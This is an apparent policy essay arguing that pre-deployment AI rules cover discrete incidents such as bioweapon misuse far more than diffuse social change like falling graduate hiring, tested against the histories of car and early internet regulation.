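# Why pre-deployment AI rules cover foreseeable misuse more than diffuse social change

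## Misuse, accidents and structural change: the distinction and the claim

Pre-deployment AI rules are the legal duties and company commitments that a developer must meet by the time it releases a model. They apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The European Union and California have put such rules into law, and the largest AI companies have written their own, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Most of the work these rules require is searching for specific disasters, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack on a power grid, or a system that escapes its operators' control. Much less of it concerns the effects of millions of people lawfully using a model that works as intended.

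One AI model could contribute to two kinds of harm. A user could persuade it to fill the gaps in a recipe for a nerve agent, then release the agent in a railway station. Several thousand employers could also find that the model drafts contracts and reconciles accounts about as well as a new graduate, and stop hiring new graduates. Nobody in those firms would be breaking a law or using the model in a way its developer would object to.

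The attack has a date, a place, victims and a culprit. Investigators can read the logs and find the answer that the model should have refused to give. If the developer had withheld the model until it refused, the attack would have been harder, perhaps impossible. The change in hiring leaves investigators far less evidence. A graduate who gets no offer cannot tell whether the reason was a model, a recession or a bad interview. Withholding the model would have deprived employers of a useful tool, and they would probably have bought a similar one from a competitor.

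The attack is a discrete incident, meaning a harmful event with a time, a place, identifiable victims and a traceable cause. The hiring freeze is diffuse change, meaning the combined effect of many small, mostly lawful uses of AI, with no single incident, culprit or date.

### Misuse, accident, structure

The usual terms for this contrast come from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm by a person who uses a system for a wrongful purpose, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both ideas focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, and so on remedies that act at that step, such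 as punishing the user or improving the engineering. They added a structural perspective, in which a technology can also do harm by changing people's incentives and surroundings, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended.

Their example is the European railway system in 1914. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and fully or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but on this reading they contributed to the war while working as designed and without anyone misusing them.

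One can separate the perspectives by asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have substantially reduced the risk. In misuse, that agent is the malicious person, and in an accident it is an engineer who could have been more patient or careful. In a structural case, changing any single agent's behaviour leaves the risk roughly where it was. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. The hiring freeze is structural by this test, because one employer who goes on recruiting graduates alters almost nothing and may lose business to those who stop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves list labour displacement among the structural effects of AI, along with monopoly and the erosion of privacy.

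Structural pressures can also affect how a technology is built. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

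### Objections to the categories

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) describe the Uber crash as partly an accident and partly a structural failure. They treat structure as a way of looking at risks, not as a separate category of risk. Incentives contribute to most accidents and misuse, so in their view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, one of them wrote that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three.

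The AI researcher David Krueger criticizes the distinction more harshly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argues that "accident" suggests something unpredictable, which excuses developers who should have known better. He also argues that "misuse" suggests a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal gain. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that "structural" is the more forgiving word, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas they blame no one in particular for a structural fault. Krueger accepted this point, but worried that talk of accidents implies that the solution is more careful developers, when incentives will keep pushing developers to be less careful.

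Research on industrial disasters mostly supports Krueger on this point. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three technological disasters to argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes people who do risk management for its own sake, with little effect on the risk. If that is right, incentives can undermine even the tests that developers run to catch accidents.

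These objections defeat any attempt to count how many AI risks are structural. They do less damage to a different question, which is what form a harm takes when it arrives. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings and still contrasts a "finite accident or attack" with the slow erosion of trust or social cohesion. Cause and form vary separately:

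| Main cause | Discrete incident | Diffuse change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user makes a nerve agent with a model's help | Cheap machine-written misinformation wears down trust in what people read |
| Accident | An AI agent overloads a transmission line and causes a power cut | A health-care model underestimates the needs of Black patients |
| Structure | A car kills a pedestrian after engineers under pressure switch off its brake | Employers lawfully stop hiring junior staff |

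Many real cases belong in more than one row, but the columns are easier to tell apart. *Unsafe at any AUC* discusses a health-care model whose developers looked for bias but still made a plain mistake. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, and the developers' proxy for medical need hid this difference. Nobody could identify the day the harm happened.

Some cases are hard to classify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe AI that helps states track one another's missile submarines, leading a frightened government to strike first in a crisis. The resulting nuclear war would be a distinct event with identifiable victims, as in many cases of misuse or accident. But AI would contribute to it by making governments afraid, and the fighting need not involve AI at all, so testing a model would probably not reveal the risk.

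### What "foreseeable" means in law

California's SB 53 uses the word "foreseeable", which has a long legal history, in its definition of catastrophic risk. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it when acting. American courts use the idea in negligence cases to decide who must pay for an injury. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, lists three main factors in negligence, reproduced in H2O's *Breach of Duty*: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions needed to reduce it. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), foreseeability can come up at three points in one case: whether the defendant owed anyone a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the injury was too remote from the breach.

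A harm can be foreseeable even when the exact sequence of events is not. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a case in which a burning rat set off a gasoline explosion. The court imposed liability even though no reasonable person would have predicted the rat, because an explosion is the kind of harm one expects from gasoline.

Judges must then decide what counts as a kind of thing, and that decision can settle the case. *Foreseeability Conventions* (2023), an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, discusses the torts scholar Clarence Morris's old complaint that an event looks unforeseeable when described in detail and foreseeable when described generally. The article argues that courts handle this problem by relying on conventions. In January 1959 a badly moored grain ship broke loose on the Buffalo River, struck another ship, and jammed with it in a drawbridge, backing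 up the river and flooding factories for miles upstream. The owners of the flooded property could recover their losses. A plaintiff whose grain was on a ship below the wrecked bridge could not, because the loss was purely economic, and courts by convention treat such losses as unforeseeable.

In ordinary English, a fall in junior hiring is one of the most foreseeable effects of a machine that does junior work. But the graduates' loss is purely economic, which negligence law generally doesn't compensate, and it is hard to say who was careless. Courts have made exceptions for sailors who lose wages when somebody damages their ship, and for people whose livelihood depends on a natural resource that a polluter destroys. But even proposals to widen liability for AI tend to leave out purely economic loss. Abungu wants courts to accept that autonomous AI agents may foreseeably injure people through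 misalignment, malfunction or misuse, but confines the argument to personal injury, which the law has long favoured over commercial interests.

### What a rule can do before release

A pre-deployment rule can require a developer to test a model, disclose the results, mitigate the danger, delay the release, or cancel it. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act combines several of these requirements. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the company identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process until they are.

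*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, in fields from chemical weapons to democratic processes, on 27 ways to reduce risk. The experts favored three in particular: outside audits before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and the sharing of incident reports and security information. The survey records expert opinion and gives little evidence of how well the measures work in practice.

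Testing and filtering work better against misuse than against diffuse social change. A tester can check whether a model will give out a nerve-agent recipe. She can also measure how well it does a junior accountant's tasks, but she can't tell from the score how many firms will use the model for that work. A filter can block questions about toxins, but it can't distinguish a spreadsheet that helps an employee from one that replaces her. Disclosure and delay are less limited, since a developer could publish even a rough forecast of the effects on employment, or wait while governments prepare.

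### The claim, and what would count against it

Pre-deployment rules for frontier models give developers firm duties to look for discrete incidents, whether caused by a malicious person or a misbehaving system, and to act on what they find. The rules impose weaker duties, or none, to study and reduce diffuse change. A duty is firm if the developer must do the work and the result can alter the release.

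"Misuse" is only shorthand for what the rules cover. According to CSET, signatories of the EU code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control is not misuse, so the distinction is more between discrete incidents and diffuse change than between misuse and everything else. The claim also concerns only what happens before release. Labour law, competition law and taxes may deal with diffuse change later, which could be a sensible way to divide the work.

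Experts have paid some attention to diffuse change. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert survey of the field, has a category for systemic risks beside malicious use and malfunctions, whereas some company frameworks sort risks by what a model can do. The criteria in those frameworks can be narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, and "instantaneous or irremediable". An outcome is plausible if the company can trace a causal pathway to it and simulate a threat scenario along that pathway. A lasting shift of power to a small group might count as irremediable, but it is hard to see what threat scenario a company would simulate for it.

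*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from advanced AI. It defines structural risks by much the same one-agent test as in 2019, then excludes them because each often needs its own remedy and many call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply. This is a fair account of what one company can do, but it doesn't settle what a legislature could require.

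The best evidence against the claim would be a rule in force that names a diffuse effect, requires developers to study it before release, and lets the findings change the release. The EU code may come close. Beyond the four fixed risks, signatories must consider a wider list that includes risks to societal well-being and, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out, potential harms to democratic processes. The claim is wrong for Europe if companies file serious studies of such effects and the AI Office sends back the weak ones, but it still holds if the effects are only mentioned in an appendix that nobody acts on.

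The claim would also fail if severity alone explained which harms the rules cover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to intimate images made or shared without consent. Both are forms of misuse with identifiable victims, so being a discrete incident is not enough to get a harm into a framework. The rules may exclude only harms that are too small. If so, they should cover a very large diffuse harm, such as mass unemployment, as readily as a very large attack.

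The gap may instead exist because evidence of structural risks is still immature. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical". But developers already test for catastrophic attacks without waiting for one to happen, and Shah and colleagues defend preparing for severe harms before clear evidence exists, which weakens this explanation. Still, it predicts that legislators will add employment effects to pre-deployment rules once good data arrive, and the claim does not. If legislators do so, the gap was mostly a matter of timing.

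## The automobile: rules for drivers and vehicles, and the remaking of towns

If lawmakers neglect diffuse change only because good data come late, they should neglect it less as a technology ages. The car is old enough to test this. American states began to regulate drivers soon after 1900, and Congress began to regulate vehicle safety in 1966. Federal law eventually required manufacturers to meet crash and exhaust standards before they could sell a car, but it never made sales conditional on showing how widespread car use would change towns.

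### Drivers, pedestrians and the street

Connecticut passed the first statewide speed limits for cars in 1901, at 12 miles per hour in cities and 15 elsewhere. Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903, though Missouri required no driving test until 1952. By 1906 the median state limit in cities was 10 miles per hour, according to Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007). Such limits held cars to about the speed of horse-drawn traffic, which removed much of the reason for buying a car.

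Most city people then regarded the street as a public space that anyone, including children at play, could use if they did not endanger or obstruct others. By that standard, Norton writes, "Used as intended, the car was a misuser of streets." He estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and juries usually made the motorist pay.

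Police could hardly enforce the speed limits, so in 1923 more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population signed petitions for an ordinance that would have required every car to have a governor, a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. The petitioners wanted to prevent crashes, but the ordinance would probably also have made it harder to live twenty miles from work.

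The petition frightened the industry into organising. Motor clubs and safety councils popularised the word "jaywalker", which likened pedestrians to country bumpkins, and Boy Scouts handed cards to jaywalkers. A carmakers' trade association gave newspapers blank accident forms, compiled the completed ones, and sent back statistics with its own conclusions about blame. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who had proposed the service, said that pedestrians caused most accidents.

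In January 1925 Los Angeles began to enforce a traffic code that required downtown pedestrians to use crosswalks and obey signals. Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, had drafted it for a commission that car interests dominated, and cities across the country copied it. In 1910 most people would have said that a fast driver was misusing the street, but by 1930 they would have said this of a pedestrian crossing in the middle of the block. Before anyone can write a rule against misuse, somebody has to decide what the proper use is, and here the car industry had a large part in that decision.

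### A standard to meet before sale

Safety campaigns focused on how drivers and pedestrians behaved for another forty years. Then Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that manufacturers knew how to build cars that protected people in a crash and chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 a few months later. The Senate had approved its bill 76 to 0 and the House 371 to 0, according to a legislative history from the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress.

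The act gave the federal government power to set minimum performance standards for new vehicles and made it illegal to sell one that did not conform. Manufacturers certified their own compliance. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective criteria. The act defined safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. This definition did not cover wider social effects, such as those on local bus services.

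This was fully a pre-deployment rule, and it soon ran into trouble in court. According to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, Congress meant the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to force carmakers to develop safety technology that they would not develop on their own. But between 1968 and 1978 the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, and the agency had little for technology that nobody had yet adopted.

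One of those rulings struck down most of a standard on airbags and automatic belts because the court found the test insufficiently objective, but it left in place the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Drivers of 1974 models hated the interlock, and Congress banned it in 1974, although its defenders estimated that it might save ten thousand lives a year. Congress also strengthened the agency's power to recall defective cars. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely stopped writing new rules and relied on recalls instead, although a later federal survey traced only 2.4 per cent of crashes to vehicle failure. When rulemaking revived around 2000, the agency mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

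Mashaw and Harfst blame what they see as a slowdown in rulemaking and a surge in recalls on a legal culture that distrusts restraints imposed in advance but accepts punishment or compensation afterwards. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2013, disputed that the data show either trend. If Mashaw and Harfst are right, though, rules that apply before sale are hard to sustain even against a harm as concrete as a car crash, and advance rules are weak on diffuse change partly because they are weak in general.

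### How much safer, and why

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives the official figures:

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1997 | 2,552 | 42,013 | 1.65 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The death rate per mile fell by 77 per cent in the 45 years before the act and by 78 per cent in the 58 years after it. Sceptics emphasise this similarity. *Curbing the Regulatory State*, a commentary in Law & Liberty, puts the decline at 3.5 per cent a year before and after the agency was created, and cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. But the rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, just before Congress acted, so the earlier decline might not have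 resumed by itself.

The government's own claims have varied. *Highway Safety 1979*, a report on the first years of the federal programmes, credited them with a 39 per cent cut in the death rate since 1966, roughly the whole fall up to then. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2015), used a better method, starting from actual deaths and removing each technology in turn, using NHTSA's estimates of how well it worked. Suppose 1,000 unbelted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have reduced the number to 879, adding three-point belts would have reduced it to 510, and adding airbags to 381.

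By this method, vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Adding those 27,621 to the deaths recorded that year gives a rate of about 2.1 per 100 million miles, compared with the actual 1.14. So even with 1960 cars and no belts, the rate would have fallen by more than 60 per cent between 1966 and 2012. The estimate also overstates the effect of regulation, since it includes equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. More than half of the lives saved in 2012 were due to seat belts, which did little good until states began, in 1984, to require people to wear them. The CDC, in *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), likewise credits vehicles, roads and behaviour together. The standards saved many lives, but nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of the other causes.

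Nearly all the people saved in Kahane's total were in cars and light trucks; fewer than 3,000 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. According to PBS, the traffic death rate per person was almost the same in 1997 as in 1921. Each mile had become far safer, but Americans drove about 46 times as many. Vehicle standards can make a given journey safer without addressing the more diffuse question of whether people should need to make it.

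### Roads, zoning and the decline of the city centre

Between 1950 and 1990 the population of America's central cities fell by 17 per cent, while that of metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72 per cent. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) estimates how much of this shift highways caused. Cities already spreading outwards may have attracted more roads, so the study relies on the number of highways each city was assigned in the original interstate plan, whose main stated purpose was national defence. It finds that each new highway through a central city reduced the city's population by about 18 per cent. Brown University (2006) reported in its account of the work that central cities would have grown by about 8 per cent without the interstates.

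Rising crime and school desegregation also helped to empty the centres, and many families wanted a garden. Suburbanisation brought both gains and losses, though the people in the path of the roads had less to gain. That mixture is one reason a safety standard would have been an odd way to address it.

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 provided for 41,000 miles of interstates and committed the federal government to pay 90 per cent of the cost, mostly from fuel taxes. From 1957 to 1977 the programme displaced more than 475,000 households and a million people, according to Department of Transportation figures reported by NBC Washington. *The racist history of America's interstate highway boom* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) recounts how officials in Nashville put a curve in Interstate 40 that spared a white community in 1967. The Baker Institute, a Houston research centre, counted 843 commercial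 buildings removed from the city by highway construction during the period it studied, and every school demolished there was in a mainly Black neighbourhood.

These figures are probably too low. The Congress for the New Urbanism, which campaigns to remove urban freeways, notes that nobody has calculated a full total. Road projects have displaced at least another 82,000 households since 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times's *How we reported the story on highway displacements* (2021), and many states reported their numbers inconsistently.

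Local law also made towns more dependent on cars. Zoning codes, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1926, separated houses from shops and workplaces and often limited the number of homes per acre, so more errands required a car. Columbus, Ohio, began requiring parking spaces with new apartment buildings in 1923, and after the Second World War most American cities adopted such minimums for shops and offices too. Because builders had to meet these minimums before getting a permit, cities were regulating cars and land use in advance, but they did so by requiring room for more cars.

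Transit ridership fell from about 23 billion trips in 1946 to fewer than 7 billion a year by the early 1970s. A popular explanation for the decline is that General Motors destroyed the streetcars. GM, Firestone, Standard Oil of California and other companies did finance National City Lines, which bought transit systems in dozens of cities and replaced many of their streetcars with buses. In 1949 a federal jury convicted the companies of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to those systems, but acquitted them of conspiring to control the transit business.

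Historians disagree about how much this mattered, but the conspiracy probably hastened a decline that had other causes. Many streetcar companies were losing money well before National City Lines existed, because cities held down their fares and cars blocked their tracks. Streetcars also disappeared from cities where National City Lines owned nothing. Norton discusses Scott Bottles, who concluded in his study of Los Angeles that the public chose the car over transit. Other historians Norton cites think that planners and car interests made the choice for the public by rebuilding the city around driving.

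### Smog, a diffuse harm that got a standard

*Unsafe at Any Speed* also has a chapter on air pollution, where the law developed differently. In July 1943 a haze settled on Los Angeles and stung people's eyes so badly that some suspected a Japanese gas attack. Officials first blamed a synthetic-rubber plant, but the haze returned after they had dealt with the plant. They then pursued smoke and sulphur from factories and refineries, the usual causes in older industrial cities, with disappointing results. Millions of drivers, each adding a small amount of pollution, were a less obvious source.

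Arie Haagen-Smit, a biochemist at Caltech who had been studying the flavour of pineapples, drew Los Angeles air through cold traps and analysed what condensed. He found oxidised organic compounds that no chimney was emitting. In the early 1950s he showed that ozone forms when sunlight acts on hydrocarbon vapours and nitrogen oxides, both of which cars emit. He confirmed that his mixtures produced ozone by using bent strips of rubber, which crack quickly in it. Plants that he exposed to ozone and petrol vapour developed the same leaf damage as crops in the smog.

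Scientists working for the oil industry disputed the finding, and in 1953 Ford told a Los Angeles County official that exhaust vapours dispersed quickly and caused no pollution problem. But anyone could now run a car through a fixed driving cycle on rollers, then collect and measure the exhaust. California applied exhaust standards to new cars from the 1966 model year, and the federal government followed for 1968.

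The Clean Air Act of 1970 went much further, requiring a 90 per cent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Manufacturers also needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell a model, whereas under the 1966 safety act they certified their own compliance. The government postponed the deadlines several times, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters. The EPA now says new cars emit about 99 per cent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

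Nobody could trace a child's asthma to a particular car, but regulators did not need to do so to limit emissions. Haagen-Smit had linked the haze to particular gases, every car emitted a measurable quantity of them, and engineers could reduce that quantity without changing where anyone lived or worked. An equivalent standard for suburbanisation would have to specify how much a single car contributed to a town's decline.

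The parts of the 1970 act that went beyond regulating car exhaust fared badly. States with the worst air had to consider limits on driving, and in 1973 the EPA proposed petrol rationing for Los Angeles and parking surcharges in several cities. The public objected, as it had to the ignition interlock. In 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring the surcharges, and the rationing never happened. The government had changed cars but largely failed to change how much people drove, although the science was settled and a statute was in force.

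### What contemporaries foresaw

Smog was the effect that surprised people. Around 1900 many reformers welcomed the car as a clean replacement for the horse, which covered city streets in manure. They could not have foreseen that sunlight would turn exhaust into haze, because nobody had yet worked out the chemistry.

The spread of cities was expected. Planners in the early twentieth century had wanted it as a cure for crowding. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, General Motors showed millions of visitors a model of America in 1960, with expressways running through cities and homes set apart from shops and factories. In 1944, a federal committee on interregional highways warned that the new routes would strongly shape how cities developed, and urged planners to place them with that in mind.

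When experts were wrong, it was often about the direction of an effect. Many engineers and officials in the 1950s expected urban freeways to relieve congestion and revive downtowns, but Baum-Snow's results suggest that the freeways reduced the population of central cities. Even the critic Lewis Mumford had once thought the car would free people from the cramped industrial city. By 1958 he wrote that the kindest assumption about Congress was that it had no idea what it was doing when it voted for the highways.

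Displacement was easy to foresee, since anyone with a route map could count the houses in the way. The 1956 act required a state planning a federally funded highway through or around a town to certify that it had offered a public hearing and considered the economic effects of the location. But the highway department that wanted to build the road did the certifying. In 1961, according to the Federal Highway Administration, President Kennedy asked officials to plan freeways and urban renewal together and called for legislation to help displaced families. Congress did not make relocation payments mandatory across federal programmes until 1970. The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the effects of their projects in advance, took effect the same year.

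Foresight is therefore a poor explanation for which effects of the car became subject to a standard. Every new model has to pass an exhaust test because of a harm that almost nobody predicted. The dispersed city led to no such standard, even though General Motors had built a scale model of it and invited the public to see it.

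## The internet and social media: from indecency and piracy to systemic risk

American states licensed drivers for about sixty years before Congress set safety standards for cars. Congress moved much faster with the internet. Between February 1996 and October 1998, when at most about a quarter of American households were online, it passed laws on indecency, liability for users' posts, piracy and children's data. In the same period it also addressed the structure around the new technology, trying to reshape the telephone industry and connect every school.

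### Indecency, libel, piracy and children's data

In the summer of 1995, *Time* magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn" that relied on a student's study, which other researchers soon discredited. Senator James Exon of Nebraska showed colleagues a blue binder of pornography printed from the internet. His Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996 as part of the Telecommunications Act. Anyone who knowingly sent an indecent message to a minor, or displayed "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it, could go to prison for up to two years.

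In *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court (1997) struck down the indecency provisions but left the ban on obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. Someone posting in a chat room could rarely know the age of everyone in it, so the provisions would have silenced much speech that adults had a right to exchange. The government also argued that indecent material was driving people off the internet. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that the internet was growing phenomenally, and that free expression outweighed "any theoretical but unproven benefit of censorship." A rule against diffuse harm would struggle to pass that test, because its benefit is nearly always unproven while the technology is new. The test applied widely because the decision gave online speech the same protection as print, as MTSU, a Tennessee university with a First Amendment research centre, notes.

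Section 230 of the act survived. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be held liable for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy screened its message boards, and the court thought this made it a publisher. A rival that screened nothing had escaped a similar claim in 1991, so the safest policy for a service was to leave everything up. Section 230 removed that incentive by barring courts from treating a service as the publisher of what somebody else posts, and by letting services remove material in good faith without becoming liable. Congress was thinking about who should be liable for individual defamatory posts. But judges soon read the immunity broadly, and it later protected companies from many claims that nobody had discussed in 1996.

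The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of October 1998 dealt with piracy by setting a procedure for complaints about particular files. A website host that follows the procedure avoids paying damages for its users' infringements. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the copy, and the host promptly takes the copy down. If the user objects, the host restores it after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner sues.

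The DMCA also banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Here Congress did consider a side effect, that locks could block lawful uses such as quotation and research. It therefore delayed part of the ban for two years and had the Librarian of Congress review the harm to lawful use every three years and grant exemptions. Another clause was a pre-deployment rule for an established technology. From 2000, manufacturers could not sell an ordinary VHS recorder in the United States unless it responded to a particular copy-protection signal.

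The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), also from October 1998, followed a Federal Trade Commission survey of 212 children's websites, which found that 89 per cent collected personal information from children. Under COPPA, a site aimed at children under 13, or one that knows a user is under 13, needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects the child's data. Many social networks later responded by barring under-13s in their terms of service, but many children lied about their age to get around the ban. COPPA does not limit how long a child spends on a site, so a company that has the parent's consent can comply even if its site keeps the child up late at night.

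Sending an indecent message, publishing a libel, pirating a film and using a web form to ask a ten-year-old for her address are all separate acts that somebody commits. None of the four laws required anyone to study what would happen when most people spent hours a day online.

### Structural policy in the same years

The rest of the Telecommunications Act is the best evidence against a simple version of this story. Congress passed it by 91 votes to 5 in the Senate and 414 to 16 in the House, and its main subject was the structure of the telecommunications industry. It required local telephone companies to connect their networks to competitors' networks, lease competitors parts of their own, and sell them services at wholesale prices.

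One provision even worked like a pre-deployment rule for a diffuse effect. The Bell companies, which had inherited most of the country's local telephone monopolies when AT&T broke up in 1984, wanted to sell long-distance service. Before a Bell company could do so in its own region, it had to show the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it had met a fourteen-point checklist for opening its local network and that its entry would serve the public interest. This was a firm duty, since the FCC could refuse permission, and it rejected every application it ruled on until December 1999, when it let Bell Atlantic into the New York market.

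The competition Congress hoped for mostly did not last. Courts repeatedly overturned the FCC's rules on which parts of their networks the telephone companies had to lease, and many of the new competitors went bankrupt after 2000. By 2005 the FCC had freed the telephone companies from most duties to share their broadband lines.

The school subsidies lasted longer. Exon, who wrote the indecency law, also co-sponsored the amendment behind the programme now called E-rate, which gives schools and libraries discounts of 20 to 90 per cent on telecommunications and internet access, with the largest discounts going to the poorest areas. The share of public-school classrooms with internet access rose from 14 per cent in 1996 to 92 per cent in 2002. Some of that rise would have happened without the subsidy. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan estimated that by 2000 California's schools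 had about two-thirds more connected classrooms than they would have had without it, but found no measurable effect on test scores.

So legislators can write structural rules early and make a company wait until it meets them. But these rules dealt with structures Congress already knew well. Regulators had fought telephone monopolies for most of a century, and officials could count the schools without a connection. Long-distance companies also lobbied, for commercial reasons, to keep the Bells out of their market. Nobody had comparable evidence of what search engines or social networks would do to newspapers or friendships, and hardly anyone with money at stake was asking Congress to find out.

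### Deadlines for taking down posts

Twenty years later, governments were unhappy with how slowly platforms removed illegal material, and several imposed liability and deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and generally seven days for less obvious cases. Systematic failures could bring fines of up to €50 million.

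The companies' first reports, for January to June 2018, show what the law led them to count:

| Platform | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

YouTube logged roughly a hundred times as many NetzDG complaints as Facebook because Facebook had put its NetzDG form where few users came across it and handled most complaints under its own community standards, outside the NetzDG figures. In 2019 German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting. The figures are close to useless for judging whether public debate in Germany had become any less hateful.

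Deadlines can still have diffuse effects. The economists Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that after NetzDG, hate crimes against refugees fell somewhat more in towns where the far-right AfD party had a larger following on Facebook. The law applied to individual posts but seems to have reduced hostility offline a little, much as exhaust standards for individual cars improve a city's air.

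The EU's terrorist content regulation, which has applied since June 2022, is stricter. Hosting services have one hour to comply with a removal order from a national authority, and a company that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In the regulation's first 18 months, authorities issued only about 350 orders.

The United States has no general deadline of this kind. Instead, Congress passed a law in 2018, called FOSTA, that made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, closed its personal ads within days of the final vote in Congress. But federal agents used powers they already had to seize Backpage, the site that had prompted the law, five days before the president signed it.

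In 2021, three years after FOSTA passed, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the new offence only once and that the market had moved to sites abroad, from which American police had more trouble getting information. Sex workers said they had lost the means to screen clients. FOSTA had displaced a whole market, a diffuse change that Congress learned about from the report.

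### Effects that researchers measured late

While legislators argued about posts, newspapers were losing income to the internet. According to the Pew Research Center, American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from a peak of about $49 billion in 2005 to about $14 billion by 2018. Classified ads went first, many of them to Craigslist, which began as a San Francisco email list in 1995 and opened in other cities from 2000. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that this shift saved people who placed classified ads about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007.

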